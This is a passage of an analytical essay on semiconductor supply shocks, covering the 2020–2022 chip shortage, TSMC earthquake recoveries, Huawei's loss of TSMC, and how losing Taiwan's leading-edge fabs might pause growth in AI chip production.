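S&P argued in July 2023 that the industry had little chance of making up the lost cars and had been set back by roughly a decade. In early 2019, S&P had expected the world to build and buy more than 100 million cars a year as soon as 2022, but it now expected that only after 2030.

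The first claim is plausible. Japanese carmakers regained some of their lost production in late 2011 by adding shifts once parts arrived. In 2023 S&P estimated that there were enough chips to build 22 million vehicles a quarter, or 88 million a year, which equals its count of light vehicles built in 2019. That supply would let carmakers return to their 2019 rate of production, but not also replace the 13 million cars they had failed to build. Some carmakers had also found that they could earn more by selling fewer cars at higher prices, so they had less reason to make up the lost production.

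However, S&P's evidence for what came next was a forecast of 85.6 million vehicles in 2023, 88 million in 2024 and more than 94 million, about the level of 2018, only in 2028. The hard drive forecasts of 2012 show why such figures shouldn't be treated as a record of what happened. Only counts of vehicles built from 2023 to 2026 can test the claim, and they would have to rise well above 88 million a year for several years to show that the lost production was made up.

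The claim about a lost decade depends mostly on the 2019 forecast, and production was already falling short of that forecast before the pandemic. Production was 94.1 million in 2018, so reaching 100 million in 2022 required growth of about 1.5% a year. Instead, it fell to about 88 million in 2019. If it had then grown at 1.5% a year, with no pandemic or chip shortage, it would have reached 100 million in 2028. The 2019 slump therefore accounts for about six years of the delay, unless the industry would soon have recovered from it.

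Chips also can't explain all of the rest. S&P attributed only 524,000 missing vehicles to chips in the first half of 2023, a little over 1% of the output it expected in that period. According to Apricitas' *A Global Perspective on the Car Shortage*, Chinese and American production in early 2023 was slightly above its pre-pandemic level, while German production was 25% below its 2018 level, partly because of the energy crisis. S&P calls the chip shortage one of several causes.

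At growth of 1.5% a year, a ten-year delay amounts to a shortfall of only 14%. For AI hardware growing 2.25-fold a year, the same shortfall would amount to a delay of about ten weeks.

### Over-ordering and the glut of 2023

By April 2023 the shortage had turned into an oversupply, which Gartner (2023) reported was raising inventories and lowering prices as demand for electronics weakened, first among consumers and then among businesses. Chip sales in the fourth quarter of 2022 were already 14.7% lower than a year earlier, according to SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 3.2% in 2022 Despite Second-Half Slowdown* (2023). SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Fall in 2023* (2024) attributed the 14.3% fall in wafer shipments to weaker demand and to customers using up their stocks. Deloitte put the industry's utilisation below 70%, whereas most fabs had been running above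 90% two years earlier.

Shortages tend to produce gluts because buyers order further ahead when waits grow. S&P puts the normal wait for a chip at three to four months, and the wait in 2021 and 2022 at a year or longer. Suppose a buyer uses 100 chips a month and the wait grows from 4 months to 12. It must now have 1,200 chips on order instead of 400, so it orders 800 extra chips even though it still uses 100 a month. If the wait then shrinks back to 4 months, the buyer can stop ordering for eight months and still receive everything it needs, so the chip maker sees orders surge and then collapse.

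Buyers make the swing larger in two ways. Those who have run short want bigger stocks, so they buy extra until they have them. Some also order the same chips from several suppliers and plan to cancel the slower orders. Coffin and colleagues report that some carmakers did this. The Commerce Department's survey found no evidence of hoarding, according to Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days*. The two findings are compatible, because hoarding would show up as large stocks, while duplicate orders add only to chip makers' order books until the chips arrive. It is unknown how much of the demand in 2021 came from duplicate orders.

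The glut reached car chips later than other chips. AnandTech's *Global Semiconductor Sales Hit $526.8 Billion in 2023* reports that sales of car chips rose by 23.7% in 2023 and sales of microcontrollers by 11.4%, while total chip sales fell. Microcontroller sales then fell by 21.9% in 2024, to about 13% below their 2022 level. In February 2025, SEMI described buyers of industrial chips as still working through excess stock.

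The record sales of 2024 hide this slump. Sales were 10% higher than in 2022, but the industry bought 17% less silicon, slightly less than in 2020. In 2024, memory sales grew by 79% and logic chip sales by 21%, while sales in most other categories shrank. In 2025, sales rose further, to $791.7 billion, but the industry sold an estimated 1.05 trillion chips, fewer than in 2021, according to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*.

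### Leading-edge chips in the same years

SIA's statistics sort chips by type, not by production process, so they don't show leading-edge output directly. But leading-edge output almost certainly grew from 2020 to 2022. If mature capacity grew by 2% a year and total capacity by more than 10%, most of the growth must have come from newer processes. The large American factories that TSMC and Intel announced in this period were also for advanced chips.

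The picture for 2023 is less clear, because the phone and computer makers that buy many advanced chips were cutting back. SEMI reports fewer orders for the 12-inch wafers that advanced fabs use. But by 2024, AI data centres were driving demand for the most advanced processors and memory, while most other markets still had too much stock.

Counts of all chips would not reveal even a total loss of AI chips anyway, because AI chips are such a small share of the units sold. Deloitte expects them to bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026 from fewer than 20 million units, which is about 0.002% of the chips sold in a year. (Deloitte gives the share as 0.2%, apparently by mistake.)

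### A shortage without a loss of factories

Total chip output looks like an ordinary boom and slump. Its growth rose above the long-run rate in 2021 and fell back in 2023, and the shortage coincided with the boom. Car output did suffer a supply shock. The part caused by chips was a temporary dip that had nearly ended by early 2023, though the lost production was unlikely to be made up later. Car output also seems to have settled at a lower level than the 2019 forecast, but much of that gap came from the slump before the pandemic.

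The industry's response to the rush of orders is the useful evidence for forecasters. Sales of chip-making machines rose 44%, from $71.2 billion in 2020 to $102.6 billion in 2021 (SEMI 2022). SEMI later expected 109 new fabs to start up between 2022 and 2026. Fabs take years to build, so most of that capacity would come too late for the buyers whose orders had prompted it. The Chicago Fed warned in October 2022, when sales were already falling, that so much investment might overshoot.

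The same figures are much less informative about recovery from the loss of existing fabs. In 2021 every chip maker could expand from a full set of working fabs, with its engineers and suppliers in place. If half of the fabs were gone, the other half would have to double their output to restore the previous total. That would take about three and a half years at the industry's 2021 growth rate for integrated circuits, which was 22%, and growth fell to about 4% the next year. Part of the 22% also came from running existing fabs harder, which chip makers can do only once.

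Carmakers waited two to three years for their supply to recover, but that doesn't measure how long new factories alone would have taken to end the shortage either, because demand from other customers also fell. Phone and computer makers began to need fewer chips in 2022, and some chip makers moved the freed capacity back to car chips.

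## Has anyone lost the supply of leading-edge chips before?

The world has never lost most of its supply of leading-edge chips. Earthquakes have stopped advanced fabs in Taiwan several times, but only for days. The longest loss affected a single company, the Chinese phone and telecoms manufacturer Huawei. American export rules cut it off from TSMC's advanced production in September 2020. Three years later Huawei sold a phone with a new advanced processor made in China, using a generation of chip-making that TSMC had introduced about five years earlier, in 2018. By late 2025 that gap had not narrowed.

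### The 1999 earthquake

The earthquake of 21 September 1999 stopped the fabs at Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC had six. TSMC's buildings and its air and water systems withstood the shaking, but the park lost electricity. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC had a quarter of its usual power on day 3 and all of it on day 5.

Semiconductor Digest also puts wafer production at 90% of normal on day 8, which is probably too high. TSMC (1999) announced that day that 90% of its machines were cleared to run, but it expected "wafer moves", the processing steps its fabs complete, to reach only 80% of normal by the end of the month. Wafer moves passed 90% of normal about ten days after the earthquake, according to TSMC's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd. Announces Third Quarter Results* (1999).

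TSMC first estimated that it would scrap 28,000 wafers, then lowered the figure to 23,000, about 5% of its own fabs' quarterly capacity. It expected to lose NT$2.8 billion in sales, or roughly 13 days' worth at that quarter's rate. Its Taiwanese rival UMC expected to lose 25% of September's revenue and 12.5% of October's, or about 11 days' worth in total (UMC, 1999).

TSMC nevertheless shipped a record 465,000 wafers in the third quarter, 13% more than in the second. The earthquake came only ten days before the quarter ended, and the total includes wafers that TSMC had ordered from its joint ventures. Output at its own fabs fell from 105% of nominal capacity to 96%.

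Sales then set a record in each of the next four months, and December's were 31% above the third-quarter monthly average, according to TSMC's *Monthly Sales Report* (2000). The increase may reflect TSMC's fast growth rather than recovered production, since its sales for the whole of 1999 rose 46%. Most of the lost wafers were probably never replaced. TSMC said its fabs ran above 100% of capacity in December, but they had also done so before the earthquake. CNNfn's *Taiwan chip giant soars* (2000) reports that TSMC was short of capacity throughout the year, so it could probably have sold the lost wafers in addition to the ones it made.

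The sales figures also cannot show whether TSMC returned fully to its baseline. If the earthquake had permanently set the company back by 13 days, sales growing 46% a year would have stayed 1.3% below the baseline. A gap that small would not be visible in monthly sales that rise by 8% or 10% at a time.

### The earthquakes of 2024 and 2025

TSMC strengthened its fabs after 1999. It anchored equipment, added dampers that reduce building shaking by 15% to 20%, and installed an early warning system in 2015, according to Fortune (2024). When a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck on 3 April 2024, the fabs kept their power and suffered no structural damage. More than 70% of the equipment was running again within 10 hours, and all of it before the end of the third day, according to TrendForce. In the newest fabs, more than 80% was running again within 10 hours, DIGITIMES reports.

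The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but it cost TSMC more. It shook the science park in southern Taiwan where the company makes many of its 3 nm and 5 nm chips (Taipei Times, 2025). (Chip makers name each process generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations.) TSMC did not publish a count of scrapped wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* gives a press estimate of up to 20,000 wafers affected.

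| | September 1999 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery at TSMC | Over 90% of normal processing after about ten days | All equipment within three days | No figure published |
| Wafers scrapped | 23,000 | No figure published | No figure published |
| Cost | NT$2.8 billion in sales | NT$3 billion, after insurance | NT$5.3 billion, after insurance |
| Company forecast for the quarter | | $19.6–20.4 billion | $25.0–25.8 billion |
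| Result for the quarter | 465,000 wafers | $20.8 billion | $25.5 billion |

The two recent earthquakes cost TSMC about 0.4% and 0.6% of its revenue in the affected quarters, based on figures in its annual report (TSMC, 2025). These costs are not directly comparable with the 1999 figure, which is lost sales before any insurance payment.

TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2024 beat the top of its forecast by 2%, but this doesn't show that the 2024 earthquake did no harm. TSMC (2024) published the forecast after the earthquake, so it already allowed for the damage. The forecast for the first quarter of 2025 is a better baseline because TSMC issued it five days before that year's earthquake. In February, TSMC (2025) warned that first-quarter revenue would be closer to the lower end of the forecast range, but it came in slightly above the middle, at $25.53 billion, according to insideHPC's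 *TSMC Reports Q1 YoY Revenue Growth of 42%* (2025).

A wafer spends months in a fab, so part of the loss would have appeared only in the following quarter. That quarter's revenue was $30.07 billion (TSMC, 2025), 3% above the top of a forecast made after the earthquake. Revenue also depends on prices and on which chips customers buy, so the loss of a few thousand wafers might not show in that figure.

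It is unclear whether TSMC made up these wafers. In 2024 it expected to recover most of the lost production within the quarter, and in 2025 it promised to make every effort to do so, but it did not later publish how much it had recovered. Recovery is more plausible in 2024, when seasonally weak demand for phone chips may have left some machines free, than on lines that were already full.

### Stoppages since then

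In September 2025 a power fault at a gas supplier stopped TSMC's advanced fab in Arizona for at least a few hours. Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that TSMC scrapped thousands of wafers. TSMC confirmed the supplier's power cut but not the losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*.

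A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Taiwan on 27 December 2025. Supply-chain sources quoted in TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) expected TSMC to be near full production as early as two days later. The same article cites a newspaper estimate that the chip industry lost tens of billions of Taiwan dollars. That estimate is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake* (2025), which calls the effect on quarterly output negligible because manufacturers could draw on spare capacity and stocks.

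TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which uses mature processes, took about a week to return to normal after an earthquake in late July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026).

The most serious recent stoppage was at an Intel fab in Israel, where an explosion in mid-October 2026 killed two people and halted production for about two weeks. *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Intel expects to lose about $600 million in revenue, half in the fourth quarter of 2026 and half in the first quarter of 2027. The fab's 10 nm-class process is no longer leading-edge, but Intel's latest server processors still contain parts made with it. Intel's other fabs that can run the process cannot fully replace the lost output, because demand for server chips was already straining them and some may lack approval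 to make these products.

### How a small loss becomes a large one

How much production a stoppage cuts depends partly on how much unfinished work it ruins. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* describes two power failures at fabs where Toshiba and its partners made flash memory. In one, on 8 December 2010, the voltage dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The fab was fully operating again two days later, but an analyst estimated that the dip cut its production for the quarter by 20% and the world's flash memory production by 7.5%.

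Two days are about 2% of a quarter, so most of the 20% must have been wafers already on the line, which represented weeks of work. In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut reduced the world's flash output for the quarter by an estimated 16%. Branwen quotes both estimates second-hand, but they show why the length of a stoppage is a poor measure of the output lost.

Buyers can make a supply shock worse. After the 1993 explosion at Sumitomo Chemical's resin plant, speculators rushed to buy memory chips, and the average spot price (the price for immediate delivery) more than doubled in four weeks, even though the explosion destroyed no memory chips or fabs.

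Large computer makers, which bought under long-term contracts, faced a much smaller price increase. Their average price rose 49%, from $37 in May to $55, while the spot price rose 128%. Small companies without contracts expected the increase to add $100 to $150 to the cost of each computer. Substitute resins were soon available, so much of the jump probably came from fear of a shortage when memory was already getting scarce.

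A November 2026 fire that burned about a third of a Panasonic plant in Taiwan may provide a newer test. The plant makes the copper-clad sheets used in circuit boards for AI servers. The Russian article *Уничтоженный взрывами завод Panasonic ставит под угрозу стабильные поставки серверов* (2026) cites TrendForce's estimate that the fire could affect about 4% of the world's high-end supply. Repairs and new customer approvals could take several months. Supplies were already tight, so prices may rise more than would be expected from a 4% loss.

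### How Huawei lost TSMC

Huawei designed its own phone processors and AI chips, and TSMC made them. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring any foreign company that used American technology to get a licence to make chips Huawei had designed. Every advanced fab used such technology. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei and had until 14 September to deliver the chips already in production. In August the department extended the rule to most ready-made chips that Huawei might buy instead.

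Huawei had prepared for a cut-off. Its inventories grew by 73% in 2019, to 167 billion yuan, according to its annual report. Before the deadline, TSMC also delivered a last phone processor to Huawei, the Kirin 9000, made with TSMC's newest process, 5 nm.

The stockpile delayed the fall in Huawei's phone business by only a few months. Huawei shipped about 189 million phones in 2020, according to the research firm IDC, and about 35 million in 2021, according to another firm, Omdia. Its revenue from consumer products halved, from 483 billion yuan in 2020 to 243 billion in 2021. Losing Google's apps in 2019 and selling its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020 also contributed to the fall, though the chip shortage was a large part of the reason for selling Honor. By 2024, consumer revenue had recovered to 339 billion yuan, still 30% below its 2020 level.

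Huawei returned to advanced chips on 29 August 2023, when it began selling the Mate 60 Pro. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and concluded that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the processor with a 7 nm process. SMIC did this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, because the Dutch government had not let their only manufacturer, ASML, export them to China. Older machines can produce similar patterns by exposing each layer several times, but the extra steps add cost and create more chances for defects. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, so SMIC knew it could be done.

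Most of the three years between the cut-off and Huawei's new phone went into turning a process that already worked for a small, simple chip into one that could supply a phone. Before the phone came out, TechInsights had found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale since 2021.

### Huawei's AI chips

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary, and most come from officials or unnamed sources. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of about 40% for Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, twice that of a year earlier. Each 910C combines two dies (pieces cut from a silicon wafer), which SMIC makes with its 7 nm process.

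Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of these chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for its whole AI range. These are production targets, and the 2012 hard drive forecasts show why targets shouldn't be treated as output. Nvidia was already selling millions of AI chips a year, most of them faster.

Sales of Huawei's AI chips also overstate what China could make for itself. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's AI chips after the cut-off, through orders placed by another company. That would be enough for about a million 910Cs, so some of Huawei's apparent recovery still depended on TSMC.

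### Which shape fits Huawei

The table compares the best process available to Huawei with TSMC's newest process in volume production. The lag is the time since TSMC first used the equivalent process in volume.

| Date | Best process available to Huawei | TSMC's newest process | Huawei's lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2020 | 5 nm, made by TSMC | 5 nm | None |
| August 2023 | 7 nm, made by SMIC | 3 nm | About 5 years |
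| Late 2025 | Improved 7 nm, made by SMIC | 2 nm | 5 to 7 years |

The last lag is a range because SMIC's improved process falls between two of TSMC's generations. TechInsights examined the process in a Huawei phone from late 2025 and found that it packed transistors less densely than TSMC's 5 nm process. So five years after the cut-off, Huawei had still not returned to its 2020 level. The figures are too coarse to tell whether the lag in process technology is steady, which would fit a growth pause, or widening, which would fit a slope change, but there is no sign that it is shrinking.

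Huawei looks stronger when measured by the number of chips it makes. If it made 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and meets its target for 2026, output of its main chip will have tripled in a year, faster than most estimates of growth in AI hardware. But a new production line can grow very fast from a small base, so one year of such growth does not show that Huawei is catching up.

With enough chips and electricity, a developer whose process technology is five years behind can be less than five years behind in total computing power. Huawei can partly compensate for slower chips by connecting more of them. It sells a system that links 384 of its AI chips, but it uses much more electricity than comparable Nvidia systems.

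Huawei's case is an uncertain guide to a world without TSMC, partly because only one buyer lost its supply. Huawei had accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, yet TSMC's revenue rose by 25% in 2020 because other customers wanted the capacity. Foreign suppliers that were still operating also eased the loss. The American company Qualcomm, for example, obtained a licence to sell 4G phone processors to Huawei.

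The restrictions on machines had the opposite effect. The United States limited sales of chip-making equipment to SMIC from late 2020, and to advanced Chinese fabs in general from October 2022. SMIC would probably have progressed faster if it had been free to buy EUV machines. If a disaster destroyed fabs in Taiwan, toolmakers elsewhere would want to equip the replacement fabs.

The Chinese state also paid for a large part of the effort. In May 2024 it set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Such support lets a foundry keep making chips at yields that a commercial customer would reject. Other governments might spend as much after losing TSMC, and buyers of AI chips might accept very high prices, so public money didn't necessarily make Huawei's recovery unusually fast. The net effect of all these differences is unclear, so Huawei's five-year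 lag shouldn't be used directly as an estimate for the world.

### The cases that are missing

Every recorded fab stoppage has been partial and has left most of the world's chip industry able to help. After the 1999 earthquake, teams from TSMC's equipment suppliers worked in its fabs to check and repair machines, TSMC reported six days later. By then, most of the broken masks (the plates that carry a chip's pattern) had been replaced. In 2011, up to 2,500 outside workers at a time helped Renesas at Naka. After the 1993 resin fire, other companies could supply a substitute. Even in Huawei's case, every fab outside its reach was still working, and it obtained some of their chips.

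Recorded recovery times are a selected sample, because they exist only for shocks that the industry could recover from with help. Their average is the usual time needed to repair a damaged fab while everything around it still works. A hundred more week-long stoppages would make that average more precise, but would add almost no information about losing most leading-edge fabs at once, when spare parts, repair crews and alternative factories would be scarce for everyone.

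Recovery times also exist only for fabs and production lines that manufacturers decided to restore to their old output. Toshiba abandoned an old line after the 2011 earthquake, so that line has no recovery time to include in an average. In Taiwan, the fabs lost no buildings and very few machines in these three earthquakes, so TSMC never had to replace a whole advanced fab.

The recovery times are therefore closer to minimums than to typical values for a much larger loss. After the 1999 earthquake, TSMC took about ten days to restart fabs that were largely intact, with help from its suppliers and without full power for half of that time. A company that had to replace the fab itself would first need a building, machines and people who knew the process, and the earthquakes don't show how long getting them would take.

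## What would be different if Taiwan's leading-edge factories were lost?

Losing Taiwan's leading-edge factories would remove most of the world's advanced chip capacity at once, and the remaining producers have almost no spare capacity. After the floods and the earthquake of 2011, manufacturers repaired their damaged factories. After a war over Taiwan, they might have to build new ones, which takes years even with experienced engineers and a normal supply of machines. A long pause in growth is therefore much more likely than the quick return to previous output seen in 2011. AI chip output could still recover sooner than advanced chip output overall, because AI companies could outbid phone and computer makers for the remaining factories' capacity.

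### How much of the world's output is in Taiwan

Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026), which uses capacity data from 2024. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), a summary by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, reported that Taiwan had 92% of capacity for processes below 10 nm and South Korea had the other 8%. Taiwan's share may have fallen since then because other countries have built advanced fabs. Some of the difference probably also comes from the definition, because the older count gave the United States no share even though Intel was making its processors there.

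Taiwan's share of AI chips today is higher than either figure suggests. Lawfare reports that Taiwan produces virtually all the advanced chips that train and run leading AI models. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Much of the capacity outside Taiwan is used for other products. Samsung makes about a third of its own phone processors, and Intel's processors are in more than 70% of PCs.

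TSMC's Arizona fab already produces chips, and the company plans to open another there sooner than it first expected, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025). But Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that Arizona makes only a portion of TSMC's advanced chips, and that those chips go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Packaging an AI accelerator is a demanding step that joins processor dies and stacks of fast memory in one unit, usually with a TSMC technology called CoWoS. Tom's Hardware reports that such packaging remains concentrated in Taiwan even as new fabs open in Arizona and Texas. Intel and Samsung package some of their advanced chips elsewhere, but a chip designed for CoWoS can't simply be moved to their lines.

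In the first months after Taiwan's leading-edge fabs were lost, the world could make fewer AI chips than the 38% of capacity outside Taiwan suggests, because some of the surviving fabs would have no suitable chip design to produce and others would have no way to package their chips.

### The four cases side by side

The table compares a loss of Taiwan's fabs with the three past shocks on eight conditions that affect recovery.

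| Condition | Thai floods | Earthquake at Naka | Shortage of 2020–2022 | Loss of Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of world output lost | 30% of drives in one quarter | About 20% of car microcontrollers | None over a full year | 62% of leading-edge logic, nearly all AI chips |
| Spare capacity elsewhere | Some | A tenth of Naka's capacity after three months | Almost none | Almost none |
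| Buildings and machines | Mostly repairable | Repairable | Intact | Out of reach, damaged or destroyed |
| Engineers | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed | Many perhaps unavailable |
| New machines | Available within months | Makers helped with repairs | Waits of up to 30 months | Waits probably longer |
| Moving a product to another maker | Easy for most buyers | Very hard | A year or more | Probably one to several years |
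| Suppliers hit at the same time | Most | Many in Japan | Some | Many in Taiwan, perhaps also in South Korea and Japan |
| Demand afterwards | Fell within a year | Strong | Strong until 2022 | Strong for AI, unless investment collapses |

The share of capacity lost determines how much the remaining companies have to grow to restore the old total. If an industry loses 30% of its capacity, the rest has to expand by 43%. If it loses 62%, the rest has to grow 2.6-fold. That would take nearly five years at 22% a year, the rate at which integrated circuit shipments grew in 2021. Doing it in three years would require growth of 38% a year. A larger loss therefore makes the pause longer as well as the dip deeper, because the remaining companies are smaller relative to what they have to rebuild.

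Spare capacity could shorten the pause, but there is hardly any. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that customers saw TSMC's chip supply, not electricity, as the bottleneck for AI data centres. Intel's fabs were also struggling to meet demand for server chips that year. The situation resembles the 2021 shortage, except that more than half of the leading-edge fabs would be missing.

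### Could AI companies take over the surviving fabs?

Without spare capacity, AI companies would have to take existing capacity from other chip buyers. In 2020, chip makers gave carmakers' capacity to customers who ordered more and sometimes paid more. AI companies would probably be among the customers who gained capacity this time. Suppose AI chips used a fifth of the world's leading-edge wafers before the loss. The surviving 38% would then be nearly twice what AI needed, and AI chip output could in principle return to its earlier level without new fabs. Reallocation could therefore make a dip in AI more likely and a long pause less likely, while phone makers bore most of the shortage.

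But phone makers would also bid high. In the Bloomberg Economics report, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales without TSMC's advanced processes. Samsung and Intel also have their own products to protect and contracts to honour. Governments might reserve chips for weapons and communications, particularly in a war.

A design made for TSMC's process won't work unchanged in a Samsung or Intel fab. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that one manufacturer's logic chips can't directly replace another's, though memory chips often can. Engineers would have to adapt the design to the new process, make new masks and find out why early chips fail. Stratechery says it takes years to get a chip working on a new process. Making a chip then takes another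 four to six months and more than 500 stages, according to CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*.

This switch would be easier in some ways than it was for carmakers. AI chips don't need the long safety approvals that car parts do, and an AI company could accept a slower chip. Nvidia and Samsung have also worked together on large orders, since Samsung made many of Nvidia's graphics chips until 2022. Still, the redesign takes a fairly fixed time however much money is available, so it would lengthen the pause without deepening it. A company that had already prepared a version of its chip for Samsung or Intel would avoid most of the wait, but few companies want to pay for that in peacetime.

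### Whether the fabs and their engineers survive

Naka restarted within three months because its building, most of its machines and its engineers were still there. In a war, Taiwan could lose all three, or keep them but be cut off by a blockade.

In a blockade, the fabs might be undamaged but unable to import materials or export chips. Bloomberg Economics assumes that this would cut world output of advanced electronics such as smartphones by 60% while it lasted. If the blockade then ended and the machines still worked, chip output would return to its earlier level, probably within months. Restarting would take longer than the ten days or so that TSMC needed after the 1999 earthquake, because the fabs would have stood idle for much longer.

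An invasion would be more likely to destroy equipment. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to economic centres, so Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage to fabs may be unavoidable even with precise weapons. Cyberattacks or cut cables could also deprive fabs of power and water. Taiwan might also disable its own fabs. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Gaurav Yadav and Robert Reason doubt that Taiwan would demolish its most valuable industry, partly because threatening to do so would not deter China, but they find sabotage more credible. Contaminating the optics of EUV machines or altering the chemicals used to make masks would be enough to impair a fab. Engineers could do this on their own initiative, even if the government wanted to wait.

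Sabotaging the fabs or demolishing them would at first have much the same effect on the supply of chips to the rest of the world. Sabotaged fabs might be repairable if Taiwan won the war or a settlement reopened them, but demolished fabs would need replacing, so their output would be lost for at least as long as construction took.

The loss of the engineers may matter more than the loss of the buildings. At Naka, thousands of outside workers were useful because Renesas's own engineers could tell them what to do. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, too many to evacuate in a war. They suggest moving a small group with rare knowledge, most plausibly to Japan or South Korea, but think even this is unlikely. Taiwan would have to hold out long enough to evacuate them, and someone would have to know in advance who was irreplaceable.

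Yadav and Reason discuss evacuating TSMC's engineers mainly as a way to keep China from using captured fabs, but it would also help replacement fabs elsewhere. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own plants in Arizona and Japan could put the engineers to work immediately. If the engineers stayed behind or died, rivals would have to work out what TSMC knows about achieving high yields. That could slow each later generation of chips as well as the first replacement fabs, adding a slope change to the pause. Huawei's experience after 2020 also suggests a slope change, although SMIC lacked access to EUV machines as well, and American, Korean and Japanese fabs would still be able to buy them.

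### How long a new fab takes

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, cites a study of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020. They took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Wei says a new TSMC fab takes two to three years. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, but he expected that money to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the increase coming in 2028 and 2029.

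TSMC's first Arizona fab took longer, roughly three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. The company announced the fab in May 2020 and began construction in April 2021. It started moving in machines about 20 months later, in December 2022, and reached volume production about two years after that, in the last quarter of 2024. In 2023 TSMC postponed the planned start of production to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Production started slightly earlier than the revised date.

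Each step would go differently after the loss of Taiwan.

**Building** is the step an emergency could shorten most. Governments could waive permits, and crews could work around the clock, as they did at Naka. Outside help cut the Naka repair from six months to three at best. Halving the building phase of an Arizona-style fab would save ten months, but the whole project would still take nearly three years.

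Money would help less with replacing chip-making machines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that some machines took 24 to 30 months to arrive in late 2022, when the industry was only expanding, not replacing lost factories. EUV machines would probably be the tightest limit, because only ASML makes them. TSMC owned half of all ASML's machines, according to Yadav and Reason. If ASML can add a fifth to the world's installed machines each year, replacing half of them would take its entire output for two and a half years, during which no other fab could expand.

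The leading makers of chipmaking machines are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so a war confined to Taiwan would leave their factories intact. Machines that TSMC had ordered for Taiwan would also become available to other buyers. These machines might equip the first few replacement fabs quickly, with the long waits beginning after that.

**Ramp and yield.** Once the machines are in place, engineers have to adjust hundreds of steps until enough chips work. A wafer takes months to pass through the fab, so they may wait that long to see the full effect of a change. TSMC reported in early 2025 that yields in Arizona were comparable to those in Taiwan, but it had been making chips with that family of processes since 2020. Samsung or Intel would start with their own processes and yields, with no Taiwanese fab to copy.

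TSMC's Arizona project is an optimistic guide to replacing Taiwan's factories. TSMC built one fab there, for a process it had mastered years earlier, while thousands of its engineers in Taiwan were available to solve problems. It didn't have to compete with a dozen other emergency projects for the same machines and technicians, or replace Taiwan's packaging lines.

In other ways the Arizona dates are pessimistic. TSMC was building in a country where it had little recent experience of large projects, and it had no urgent need to finish because its Taiwanese fabs could supply its customers. Later fabs on the same site should go faster, since the workers, suppliers and designs are already there. Samsung and Intel would also be expanding at sites where they already make advanced chips.

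Spending more can add capacity faster, but only up to a point. *GATE* assumes that the extra cost of rapidly adding AI compute rises with about the fourth power of the pace, compared with the square for ordinary equipment. Doubling the pace would then multiply the extra cost by 16 instead of 4. These exponents were not measured, but they reflect a real difference, since a company can hire more builders within weeks while ASML's suppliers need years to expand.

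### Suppliers in trouble at the same time

TSMC's suppliers had teams in its fabs within days of the 1999 earthquake, but a war could hit the suppliers too. Tom's Hardware reports that Hsinchu Science Park alone houses more than 600 technology companies and research bodies alongside six major TSMC fabs. Taiwan also makes many of the servers that hold AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces a typical system from TSMC's fabs and packaging lines to contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron. Both are Taiwanese companies, though they have plants in other countries.

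Losing a small supplier can halt production at large fabs. BCG and SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021) gives the example of C4F6, a gas used to etch memory chips and some advanced logic chips. Worldwide sales in 2019 were only about $250 million, but a fab calibrated for the gas cannot use another. BCG and SIA estimate that if one of the three largest suppliers permanently stopped production, flash memory output could be limited for two to three years while others built new capacity. Japan has 40% of the supply and South Korea 23%, and both could be drawn into a war over Taiwan.

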